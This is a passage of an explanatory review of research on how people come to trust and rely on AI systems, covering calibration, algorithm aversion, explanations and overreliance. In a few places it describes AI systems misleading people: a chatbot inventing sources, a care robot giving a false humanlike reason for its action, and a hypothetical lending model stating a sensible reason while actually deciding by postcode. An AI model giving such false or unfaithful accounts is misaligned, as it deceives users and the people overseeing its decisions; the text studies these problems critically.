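- *Performance* is what the machine does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- *Process* is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
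- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

Danks distinguishes knowing what a machine will do from knowing why it will do it. The first corresponds to performance, and the second covers parts of process and purpose. People also infer one kind of information from another. A passenger who sees her car hold its lane on a snowy road may conclude that it doesn't need to detect the painted lines. If she knows its designers built it for freeways, she may expect it to have trouble on a farm track.

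According to Lee and See, trust with several bases is more stable than trust with only one. They cite research on close relationships that found trust was less fragile when people understood their partner's motives than when they had only seen reliable behaviour. With machines, stable trust can also be a drawback, because a passenger should quickly lose some of her trust if an update makes the car worse.

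Lee and See want people's trust in a machine to follow its abilities closely. Trust is well *calibrated* if its level matches what the machine can do. It has good *resolution* if large differences in ability produce large differences in trust, and high *specificity* if it changes with the task and the moment. If a passenger trusts her car equally on an open freeway and at a lane closure, her trust has low specificity, even if its level is right on average.

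A trusting disposition doesn't seem to make people worse at judging what a machine will do. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the automation's reliability stayed constant and participants had to notice when it failed. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research.

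### Performance trust and moral trust

People also judge whether a machine is morally good. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, confidence that a system works reliably and accurately, from moral trust, which depends on whether people see the system as ethical and sincere. Someone can lose moral trust in a chatbot because it invented a source and seemed to lie, whether or not a chatbot can intend to deceive.

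How much performance and morality matter to trust depends on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but more strongly for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. They also cite a preprint that compared 20 systems and found, for example, that performance was the better indicator of overall trust in Google Maps, while morality was the better one for autonomous killer drones.

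The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but the pattern makes sense. Nearly everyone who opens a map app wants a quick route, so the only question is whether the app will find one. People disagree about whom a drone should attack, if anyone, so better aim won't reassure someone who thinks the drone has the wrong targets.

Everett and colleagues group Lee and See's process and purpose together on the moral side. This suits purpose better than process. If the passenger learns that her car gets its lane closures from a nightly map, for example, she has learned about its process, but this affects her confidence in the car's performance, not in its ethics.

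Moral trust can also follow self-interest. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars more when the cars protect passengers than when they protect pedestrians. People are also less likely to call an AI system's unfair decision unjust when they gain from it. A car's passengers may therefore be poor judges of whether nearby pedestrians should accept the car.

### From one answer to the next

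A mental model lets a person use what she has seen a machine do to predict what it will do in new situations. This kind of prediction works fairly well with other people because their abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who can solve a college physics problem can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, though she may know nothing about Japanese literature.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

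For most random pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 judgements in all. People's inferences were regular enough that a program could predict from the text of the two questions when someone would revise an estimate.

These inferences matter because people choose which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues write the share of its answers that are right in actual use as

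Σₓ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *h*(*x*|*f*) is the proportion of the time that people give question *x* to model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance, so a model that can answer everything another model can, and more, can't get a lower score. It can score lower in actual use, because *h* depends on what people believe about each model.

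Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who discovers the limits of the first model gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. When she sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, she assumes it can do any mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, a third of its answers are wrong.

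Whether she is worse off with the second model depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose she gains one dollar from a right answer and loses *c* dollars from a wrong one. With one problem of each kind, she gains 1 dollar from the first model and 2 − *c* dollars from the second. The second model, though more capable, is therefore worse for her if a mistake costs more than a dollar.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with real models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes did little harm. But when mistakes did serious harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction.

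Participants saw only one answer at a time, from an unnamed model, whereas a regular user sees hundreds of answers and may learn where the model fails unexpectedly. Newer models also get far more of these questions right, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to predict.

One likely source of such errors is that people judge a machine by what humans find difficult. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux tested this in experiments, where people treated failure at a task easy for humans as strong evidence that an AI system was bad overall, and success at a task hard for humans as strong evidence that it was good. In their field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, people lost more trust in the chatbot when its unhelpful answers were unlike what a person would say, even though these answers were no less helpful than its other unhelpful ones.

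### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

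Four years later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. They gave people advice on questions such as how much a stranger in a photograph weighed or how high a song would climb in the charts. People relied more on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

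The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing it err, while Logg's generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Everett and colleagues likewise report that trust drops quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people also rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, and Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people were particularly averse to machines making moral decisions. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

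Losing trust in a machine after an error is sometimes reasonable. If the passenger's car drives over a row of cones, it probably has a fault that will matter at the next closure, and she should watch the road from then on. But nobody can forecast students' careers perfectly, so one bad forecast was weak evidence against the model, and people who abandoned it usually lost money.

### What it means to say that a machine understands

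People often sum up what they expect of a machine by saying that it understands something, such as calculus or English. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, shows that this can mean quite different things. It describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measured distances, and EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*². In a test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance.

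An *ability-based* account defines understanding by what a system can do. Someone who holds this view and looks only at the test might say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. A *model-based* account defines understanding by what is inside the system, such as a representation of how distance depends on time. EQUATION has such a representation and LOOK-UP doesn't. Some people would also require something more, such as a history of contact with real falling objects or conscious experience of them.

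A defender of the ability-based account can also prefer EQUATION, as long as the test includes new cases. If the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. But EQUATION would be badly wrong about a feather, so someone told that EQUATION "understands falling objects" would expect too much of it, whichever account the speaker had in mind.

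A system can also perform well without the internal model people expect it to have. Chen and colleagues describe one that learned from taxi routes and predicted routes well, but whose implicit map of the city contained impossible streets. It did much worse when the researchers who built it added detours. A driver who had used it for a month might believe that it had an accurate map of the city, and then get lost when a road was closed.

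Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 could score in the top 10% on the American bar exam. For a person, that score is good evidence of being able to handle legal problems that weren't on the exam, because of how people generally learn law. It may be much weaker evidence about a program that learned differently, and Chen and colleagues warn that inferring broader ability from the score could lead to misguided trust.

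The claim that a machine understands something justifies new expectations only as far as the evidence for it does. That evidence might be success on kinds of problems that are new to the machine, or a discovery about its internal workings. But Chen and colleagues point out that an accurate internal model is not enough if it doesn't affect what the system does.

### Reading machines as minds

People can predict a good chess program's moves by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This works because the program is good at chess, so it would not help a player predict that the program will freeze when the computer runs out of memory. Likewise, a passenger who thinks of her self-driving car as wanting to get to the airport can predict which exit it will take, but not whether it will recognise cones at dusk.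 Attributing the right aim to the car mostly helps her predict what it will do when it works properly, but she also needs to know how it might fail to decide whether to open her laptop instead of watching the road.

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez prefers the term "mindreading" because people also explain each other's behaviour by irrational desires and biases, which Dennett's method leaves out. He doubts there is good evidence that people read robots' minds. Some studies ask participants what a robot wants, which may itself suggest to them that it wants something. Results from brain scans conflict. In one study, more human-like machines produced more activity in areas associated with inferring intentions, while another found no such activity, however human the machine looked.

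Páez also finds little evidence that mindreading makes people trust robots more. He cites a 2011 meta-analysis in which a robot's performance had the largest influence on trust. His evidence goes up to 2019, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. Everett and colleagues cite a more recent preprint whose participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". But people could talk this way without attributing beliefs and desires to an AI system to predict what it will do.

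Páez worries mainly that engineers who make a robot easier to understand as if it had a mind may make it harder to see how the robot really decides. He discusses AI rationalization, a technique by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which a program explains a machine's action as if a person had done it, without trying to describe the actual process. A care robot using this technique might tell a patient that it brought her pills early because it was worried about her, when its clock was wrong. The patient would probably be pleased, but a nurse would not know that the next dose might be early too.

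Páez thinks the right balance depends on what the robot is for and how much harm it could do. The owner of a companion robot may be happy not to know how it chooses its words, while the healthcare staff responsible for it need to know. He accepts that a robot could in principle be both transparent and easy to relate to.

The care robot's explanation is misleading because it is false. Describing the robot's beliefs would be harmless if the description were accurate. "It brought the pills because it thought it was eight o'clock" treats the robot as having a mind just as much, but the nurse would know at once to check the clock.

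### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less when people had to retell the plot of a film or explain a procedure such as a recipe, which suggests that the drop was not just a loss of confidence from being asked hard questions.

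In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who use explanations of AI. They gave people without technical training explanations made with SHAP, a popular post hoc method, that each showed how much different factors had raised or lowered a single prediction. The participants, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. After the researchers tested how well they understood the model, the participants rated their own understanding lower than before.

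A loan officer could easily overestimate how well she understands a program that evaluates applicants. After reading twenty explanations that mention debt, she may feel that she knows how the program treats debt, then find that she can't say what it would do with an applicant who has large debts and a very high income. Her feeling of understanding gives her little reason to rely on the program. Trying to answer a few such questions before relying on it would take a few minutes and give her a better idea of what she doesn't know.

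### Shared values

People may also rely on a machine because it seems to share their values. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) tested this with 89 people and an imaginary hostage rescue. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and achievement, and then received advice from five artificial agents. One agent's advice reflected the participant's two most important values, the next agent's reflected the third and fourth, and so on. For instance, an agent whose advice reflected security and self-direction told the rescuer to hand the kidnapper over to the police but to choose her own equipment.

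Participants put more trust in agents whose values they rated as closer to their own. The correlation was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 would mean that the similarity and trust rankings matched perfectly. Mehrotra and colleagues had built the first agent from each person's top two values, but participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves. The researchers therefore had to compare participants' ratings of similarity with their ratings of trust, and they couldn't tell from those ratings which caused the other. Someone who liked an agent's advice might have rated it highly on both.

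### Shared decisions and shared reasons

An adviser can share a person's values and still recommend something that person doesn't want to do, or recommend what the person wants for reasons they reject. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shared values from agreement about what to do. They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a questionnaire. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas and compared advice from three chatbots.

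In one dilemma, the participant must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If she had scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, Park and colleagues treated going to the party as the choice that fit her values. The table shows the advice she would see, and how often participants across all eight dilemmas chose each type of chatbot when asked which they would want to consult.

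| What the chatbot shares | Its advice | Its reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Going will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may like advice that starts from their own values and reaches an unexpected conclusion, but the results have a simpler explanation. Two of the chatbots always recommended the favoured decision, and one recommended the alternative. If participants ignored the reasons completely and wanted the favoured decision 60% of the time, they would choose each of the first two chatbots 30% of the time and the third 40% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. When two chatbots made the same recommendation, sharing the participant's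 reasons made no detectable difference. A fourth chatbot that recommended the alternative for the other reasons would have helped to show which explanation is right.

The favoured decision was also only an inference from the questionnaire. A person who cares more about her friends than about her career may still want to stay home the night before a big presentation. The chatbot that supposedly disagreed with her would then have recommended what she already wanted to do, and given her a kind reason for doing it.

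Participants then considered using the same three chatbots for new tasks, without seeing what the chatbots would say, and this time they could refuse all three. In six tasks, including answering an apology, giving money to charity and screening job candidates, the chatbot would either be consulted or act for them. Participants refused every chatbot 12% of the time when they would only consult it and 38% of the time when it would act for them. They refused 27% of the time when a chatbot would draft a message for them to check, though the drafting tasks involved different situations. Among people who picked a chatbot, none of the three types was reliably the favourite.

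The rise from 12% to 38% is the firmest result, because the tasks were the same and only the chatbot's role changed. It also makes sense, since a person can ignore bad advice but can't take back a rejection that a chatbot has already sent to a job candidate. Participants had learned something about each chatbot's values from eight pieces of advice about other dilemmas, but almost nothing about how well it would read a CV.

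All these choices were hypothetical, and participants could not question the chatbots or see how a task turned out. Refusing or accepting help had no consequences for them, since they had no real pile of two hundred applications to screen by Friday and no real friend who might receive the wrong apology.

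## Whether explanations help people follow AI advice only when it is right

Park and colleagues couldn't mark their participants' choices as right or wrong, because questions such as whether to skip a friend's party have no known correct answer. Other researchers use questions that do have one, such as whether a hotel review is fake or which exit leads out of a maze. They show people an AI system's answer, with or without an explanation, and count how often people's final answers are correct. In many experiments, people shown explanations have accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, although designers who add explanations hope they will help people accept good advice and notice bad advice.

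### How researchers measure good reliance

Suppose a loan officer and a program each judge whether 100 past borrowers repaid their loans, and the bank's records show which answers were right. The officer answers first, then sees the program's answer and may change hers.

| Who is right at first | Borrowers | Officer's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the program | 20 | 15 |
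| Only the officer | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

Alone, the officer is right about 70 of the 100 borrowers and the program is right about 80. If she always knew which answer to trust when they disagreed, she would be right about 90. Both are wrong about the other ten. Because the question is yes-or-no, they give the same wrong answer, so seeing the program's answer would only reinforce her mistake.

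In fact, she accepts the program's answer for 15 of the 20 borrowers that only the program gets right, and overrides it for 4 of the 10 that only she gets right. Her final score is 60 + 15 + 4 = 79. The program has raised her score from 70, but the bank would have done slightly better by using the program's answers alone, which would have scored 80.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe this behaviour with two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and it is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI is wrong. For the loan officer,

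RAIR = 15/20 = 0.75 and RSR = 4/10 = 0.40.

Her score is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. If her RAIR stays at 0.75, she needs to keep at least six of her ten right answers, an RSR above 0.5, to beat the program.

Both rates leave out the 70 borrowers on whom she and the program agree from the start, but an older measure of reliance includes them. By that measure, she follows 75 of the program's 80 right answers, though she had already reached 60 of them on her own. She also follows 16 of its 20 wrong answers, though she gave up a right answer in only six of those cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' rates, and two used a third method that tracks whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

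Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either of them alone. This is a useful target for a bank, but an odd standard for judging the officer. If she accepted the program's answer in 19 of the 20 cases where only the program was right, and overrode it in only 2 of the 10 where only she was right, she would score 81 and pass, despite giving up eight right answers. The rates for the two groups of cases are more informative than a single verdict because they show this failure.

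These measures require researchers to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, but in ordinary use many people would look at the program's answer first. Committing to an answer may make people think harder or defend it more stubbornly, so the measurement itself could change how they respond to the advice.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people using it, usually by a wide margin. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made these people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether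 or not it helped them notice its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, many of whom did not pass the screening, and had about 100 people in each version of the experiment. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Everyone who received the AI's advice also saw how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

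On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%. In all three tasks, people with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but adding explanations made no significant difference.

The average hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The loan example shows how these effects can cancel out:

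| What the officer sees | Accepts when only the program is right | Overrides when only she is right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 15 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 79 |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 17 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 79 |
| Advice with an explanation that exposes errors | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 83 |

A persuasive explanation can even look helpful if the program is much better than the officer. Suppose only the program is right about 30 borrowers, and only the officer is right about 5. With the same changes in her two rates, she would gain three right answers and lose one, even though she had become worse at resisting bad advice. This is why the earlier studies couldn't show that explanations helped people judge the AI.

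The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed some obvious mistakes and learned to be wary of the AI, but say other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

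They also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Explanations don't always make people worse at resisting bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people each judge 16 hotel reviews, with advice that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result. RSR fell only from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. People who saw explanations accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice, but they weren't significantly more accurate than before they saw any advice.

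The experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. People who saw explanations that included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered, but their RSR was somewhere between 1% and 25% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. That range is too wide to tell how serious the drop was, but the pattern matches the second row of the table.

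### Making people think first

People might catch more errors if they thought about the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, found the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar taste. A simulated AI suggested answers and estimated how much each would change the meal's carbohydrates and flavour. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

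Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others went through what the researchers call cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision to make people think. They had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the AI, or click a button to see its suggestion.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

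The forcing designs also brought no overall gain, as people found the right ingredient in 57% of all meals with forcing and 56% with immediate explanations. Since people did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. Rough arithmetic from the averages suggests a fall from about 72% to 67%. Forcing may have made people more sceptical of all advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

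Scepticism could still be worthwhile where following a bad suggestion does far more harm than ignoring a good one. People who said they trusted the AI more, or would like to use the system often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that asked customers which design they liked could easily choose the one that made them most likely to follow bad advice.

The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it shows that the timing of advice matters, but not whether the explanations helped or harmed anyone.

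### Making errors cheaper to find

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people don't accept bad advice just because they are gullible or dislike thinking. They weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

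where *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking will reveal the error and let her correct it, *L* is what the error would cost her, and *c* is the cost of her effort. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking always works and an error costs her 50 cents, then checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. An explanation can help by lowering *c* or raising *d*. If it takes as long to check as the original question takes to answer, she may reasonably ignore it.

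Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations help people follow AI advice only when it is right, in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit, and in some versions it also highlighted the path. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

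In the first study, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the AI only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), which took a lot of work to solve alone but little work to check by following the coloured line. It didn't reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, which people could solve without much trouble. The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too, so their theory didn't predict exactly how hard a task must be for the path to help.

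The later studies varied effort and reward in other ways. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check than a coloured line, and overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use. It also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer. These results are hard to explain if accepting bad advice is just a fixed weakness of human thinking.

Mazes suit explanations unusually well because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The explanation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't show how the AI actually chose the exit. By contrast, highlighting words in a hotel review makes the AI's answer more vivid but not much easier to check. The highlights may accurately show which words influenced the AI's answer, but the reader still has to decide whether an enthusiastic phrase about the lobby means that the review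 is fake.

By the same reasoning, people would reasonably check a more accurate system less, and a larger share of its errors would get past them. If the AI in the 50-cent example were wrong only 1% of the time, checking would be worth at most half a cent of effort. Checking less may be a good trade-off when the person checking bears the consequences of an error, but not when someone else does, such as a patient whose doctor is in a hurry.

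### The meta-analysis of humans working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper uses Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores.

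People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). If scores typically varied by 10 points, the second difference would be a loss of 2.3 points. The loan officer is a mild example of both results, improving from 70 to 79 with the program's help but falling short of the program's own 80.

The outcome depended a great deal on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In each of the two below, the AI was right 73% of the time:

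| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can reject a mistaken label at a glance, while most people have little idea what a fake review looks like.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to them, but that seems too strong. The average could be near zero because some explanations expose errors while others only persuade people to accept the advice. The comparison is also mostly between experiments with different tasks and people, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the explanation. The results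 varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues say much of that variation remains unexplained.

In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options. In the smaller number where people created something, such as a text or an image, combining people with AI seemed to help, though the gain wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Few involved anything like today's chatbots, which explain nearly every answer even when no one asks.

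### Fluent answers from language models

A language model usually gives supporting details with its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call these details an explanation because they are meant to show why the answer is correct, though they may not show how the model reached it.

The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants treated contradictions as a warning and looked for sources to check ChatGPT's answers.

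Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, which let them vary whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources did better because they reduced acceptance of wrong answers while still increasing acceptance of right ones, though by less than explanations did. This fits the idea that making answers easier to check helps, since a link can take readers to a page the model didn't write instead of giving them more of the model's own claims.

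Language models sometimes link to pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Sources can also reassure people who never open them. In the experiment, people who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. For example, if a model says that Tokyo has hosted more Summer Olympics than Paris, then lists three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo, a reader who knows nothing about the Olympics can still see that something is wrong. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

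If contradictions warn people that an answer may be wrong, a model that contradicts itself less could be more dangerous even if it is wrong just as often. For example, a developer might train a model to remove the contradiction from the Olympics answer, and the model could do so by dropping the list of Games and keeping the false conclusion. The reader would then lose her only clue that the conclusion was false.

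The length of an explanation can also mislead people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, in both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

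Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two problems. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. If the model gives an answer a 60% chance of being right and a reader gives it 85%, the gap is 25 points. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. A reader who is 70% confident in every answer could be well calibrated on average but not know which answers to check.

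Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of explanations to match the model's confidence, so that explanations of low-confidence answers sounded unsure. This gives people information they can't get when every answer sounds certain. But it depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, since a wrong answer given with high confidence will still sound certain. Better estimates of accuracy also don't guarantee better decisions, because someone who learns that an answer has a 60% chance of being right may still have nothing better to go on.

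Newer experiments suggest that improving ordinary explanations hasn't solved the problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that plain-language explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the advice was split by type of data. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns that the improvement isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

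When an AI is usually right, an explanation can raise people's reliance scores without making them better at spotting its errors. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. They will follow four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, so their overall score will rise by three points. A company that reported only the overall score could claim that its explanations promote appropriate reliance, even though telling people to trust the AI more might have had the same effect.

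Reliance on AI also seems to be related to what people choose to look at. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use both the AI's explanations and the evidence underneath them. Those who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more often and the evidence less. The correlations were fairly weak (0.26 for explanations) and don't show what caused what. Reading the evidence may make people more independent, or people who already doubt the AI may be more likely to read it. If the second is true, putting a link to the evidence under every answer will be least useful to people who trust the AI too much, because they are less likely to click on it.

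### Experts, high stakes and long use

Most of these experiments recruited ordinary people online for a short task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers decide when the AI is wrong, but it can also make errors easier to spot than they would be in practice. For example, a mistake by a real navigation program wouldn't always show up as a line drawn through a wall.

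Experts might be better at judging when to follow AI advice. A radiologist can check a highlighted shadow on a mammogram faster than a layperson and is more likely to recognise a harmless one. The bird experiment suggests that this kind of skill helps people reject bad advice. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, and doctors have less time per case than people paid to solve mazes. Only experiments with experts doing their own work can show whether skill or time pressure matters more.

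According to the cost account, high stakes should also make people check more carefully, and the extra pay in the maze study had that effect. But a few dollars of extra pay are a poor guide to how people behave when the stakes are a cancer diagnosis. The radiologist may care a great deal about her patients and still have forty scans to read before lunch. She may also worry that colleagues will blame her more for overriding a correct program than for following a wrong one, which would make overriding the program seem riskier to her.

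Researchers can't calculate these measures for personal advice, such as whether to go to a friend's party. Park and colleagues cite evidence that people examine an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so a better measure for such advice might be whether people notice a bad argument for a conclusion they like.

Nearly all the experiments also concern advice, which has no effect until someone accepts it. A self-driving car, however, carries out its decision unless the passenger intervenes, and it may reach the cones before she finishes an explanation that takes ten seconds to read. A highlighted path on her screen could still help if it appeared early enough and clearly showed that the car was going to drive into the closed lane.

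Few studies have looked at long-term use. In the maze study, people who worked on the smaller mazes saw six wrong suggestions in thirty, so they had good reason to stay alert. A radiologist whose program gives bad advice once in 500 scans might work for two weeks without seeing an error. By then she may have stopped looking at the program's explanations, and so miss the one that would have shown her the mistake.

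## Whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones

Unlike the radiologist's program, which can highlight a shadow on a scan but can't explain why it matters, language models give reasons in words. Suppose a bank replaces its lending network with a language model, which refuses a woman's application and gives as its reason that her debts are too large for her income. This seems to give the loan officer what understanding-based trust requires, because knowing why the model refused this woman should help the officer predict its decision on the next applicant. But if the model actually refused her because of her postcode, the officer will predict wrongly, and the stated reason is so sensible that the officer probably won't check it.

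### Reasons written before and after the answer

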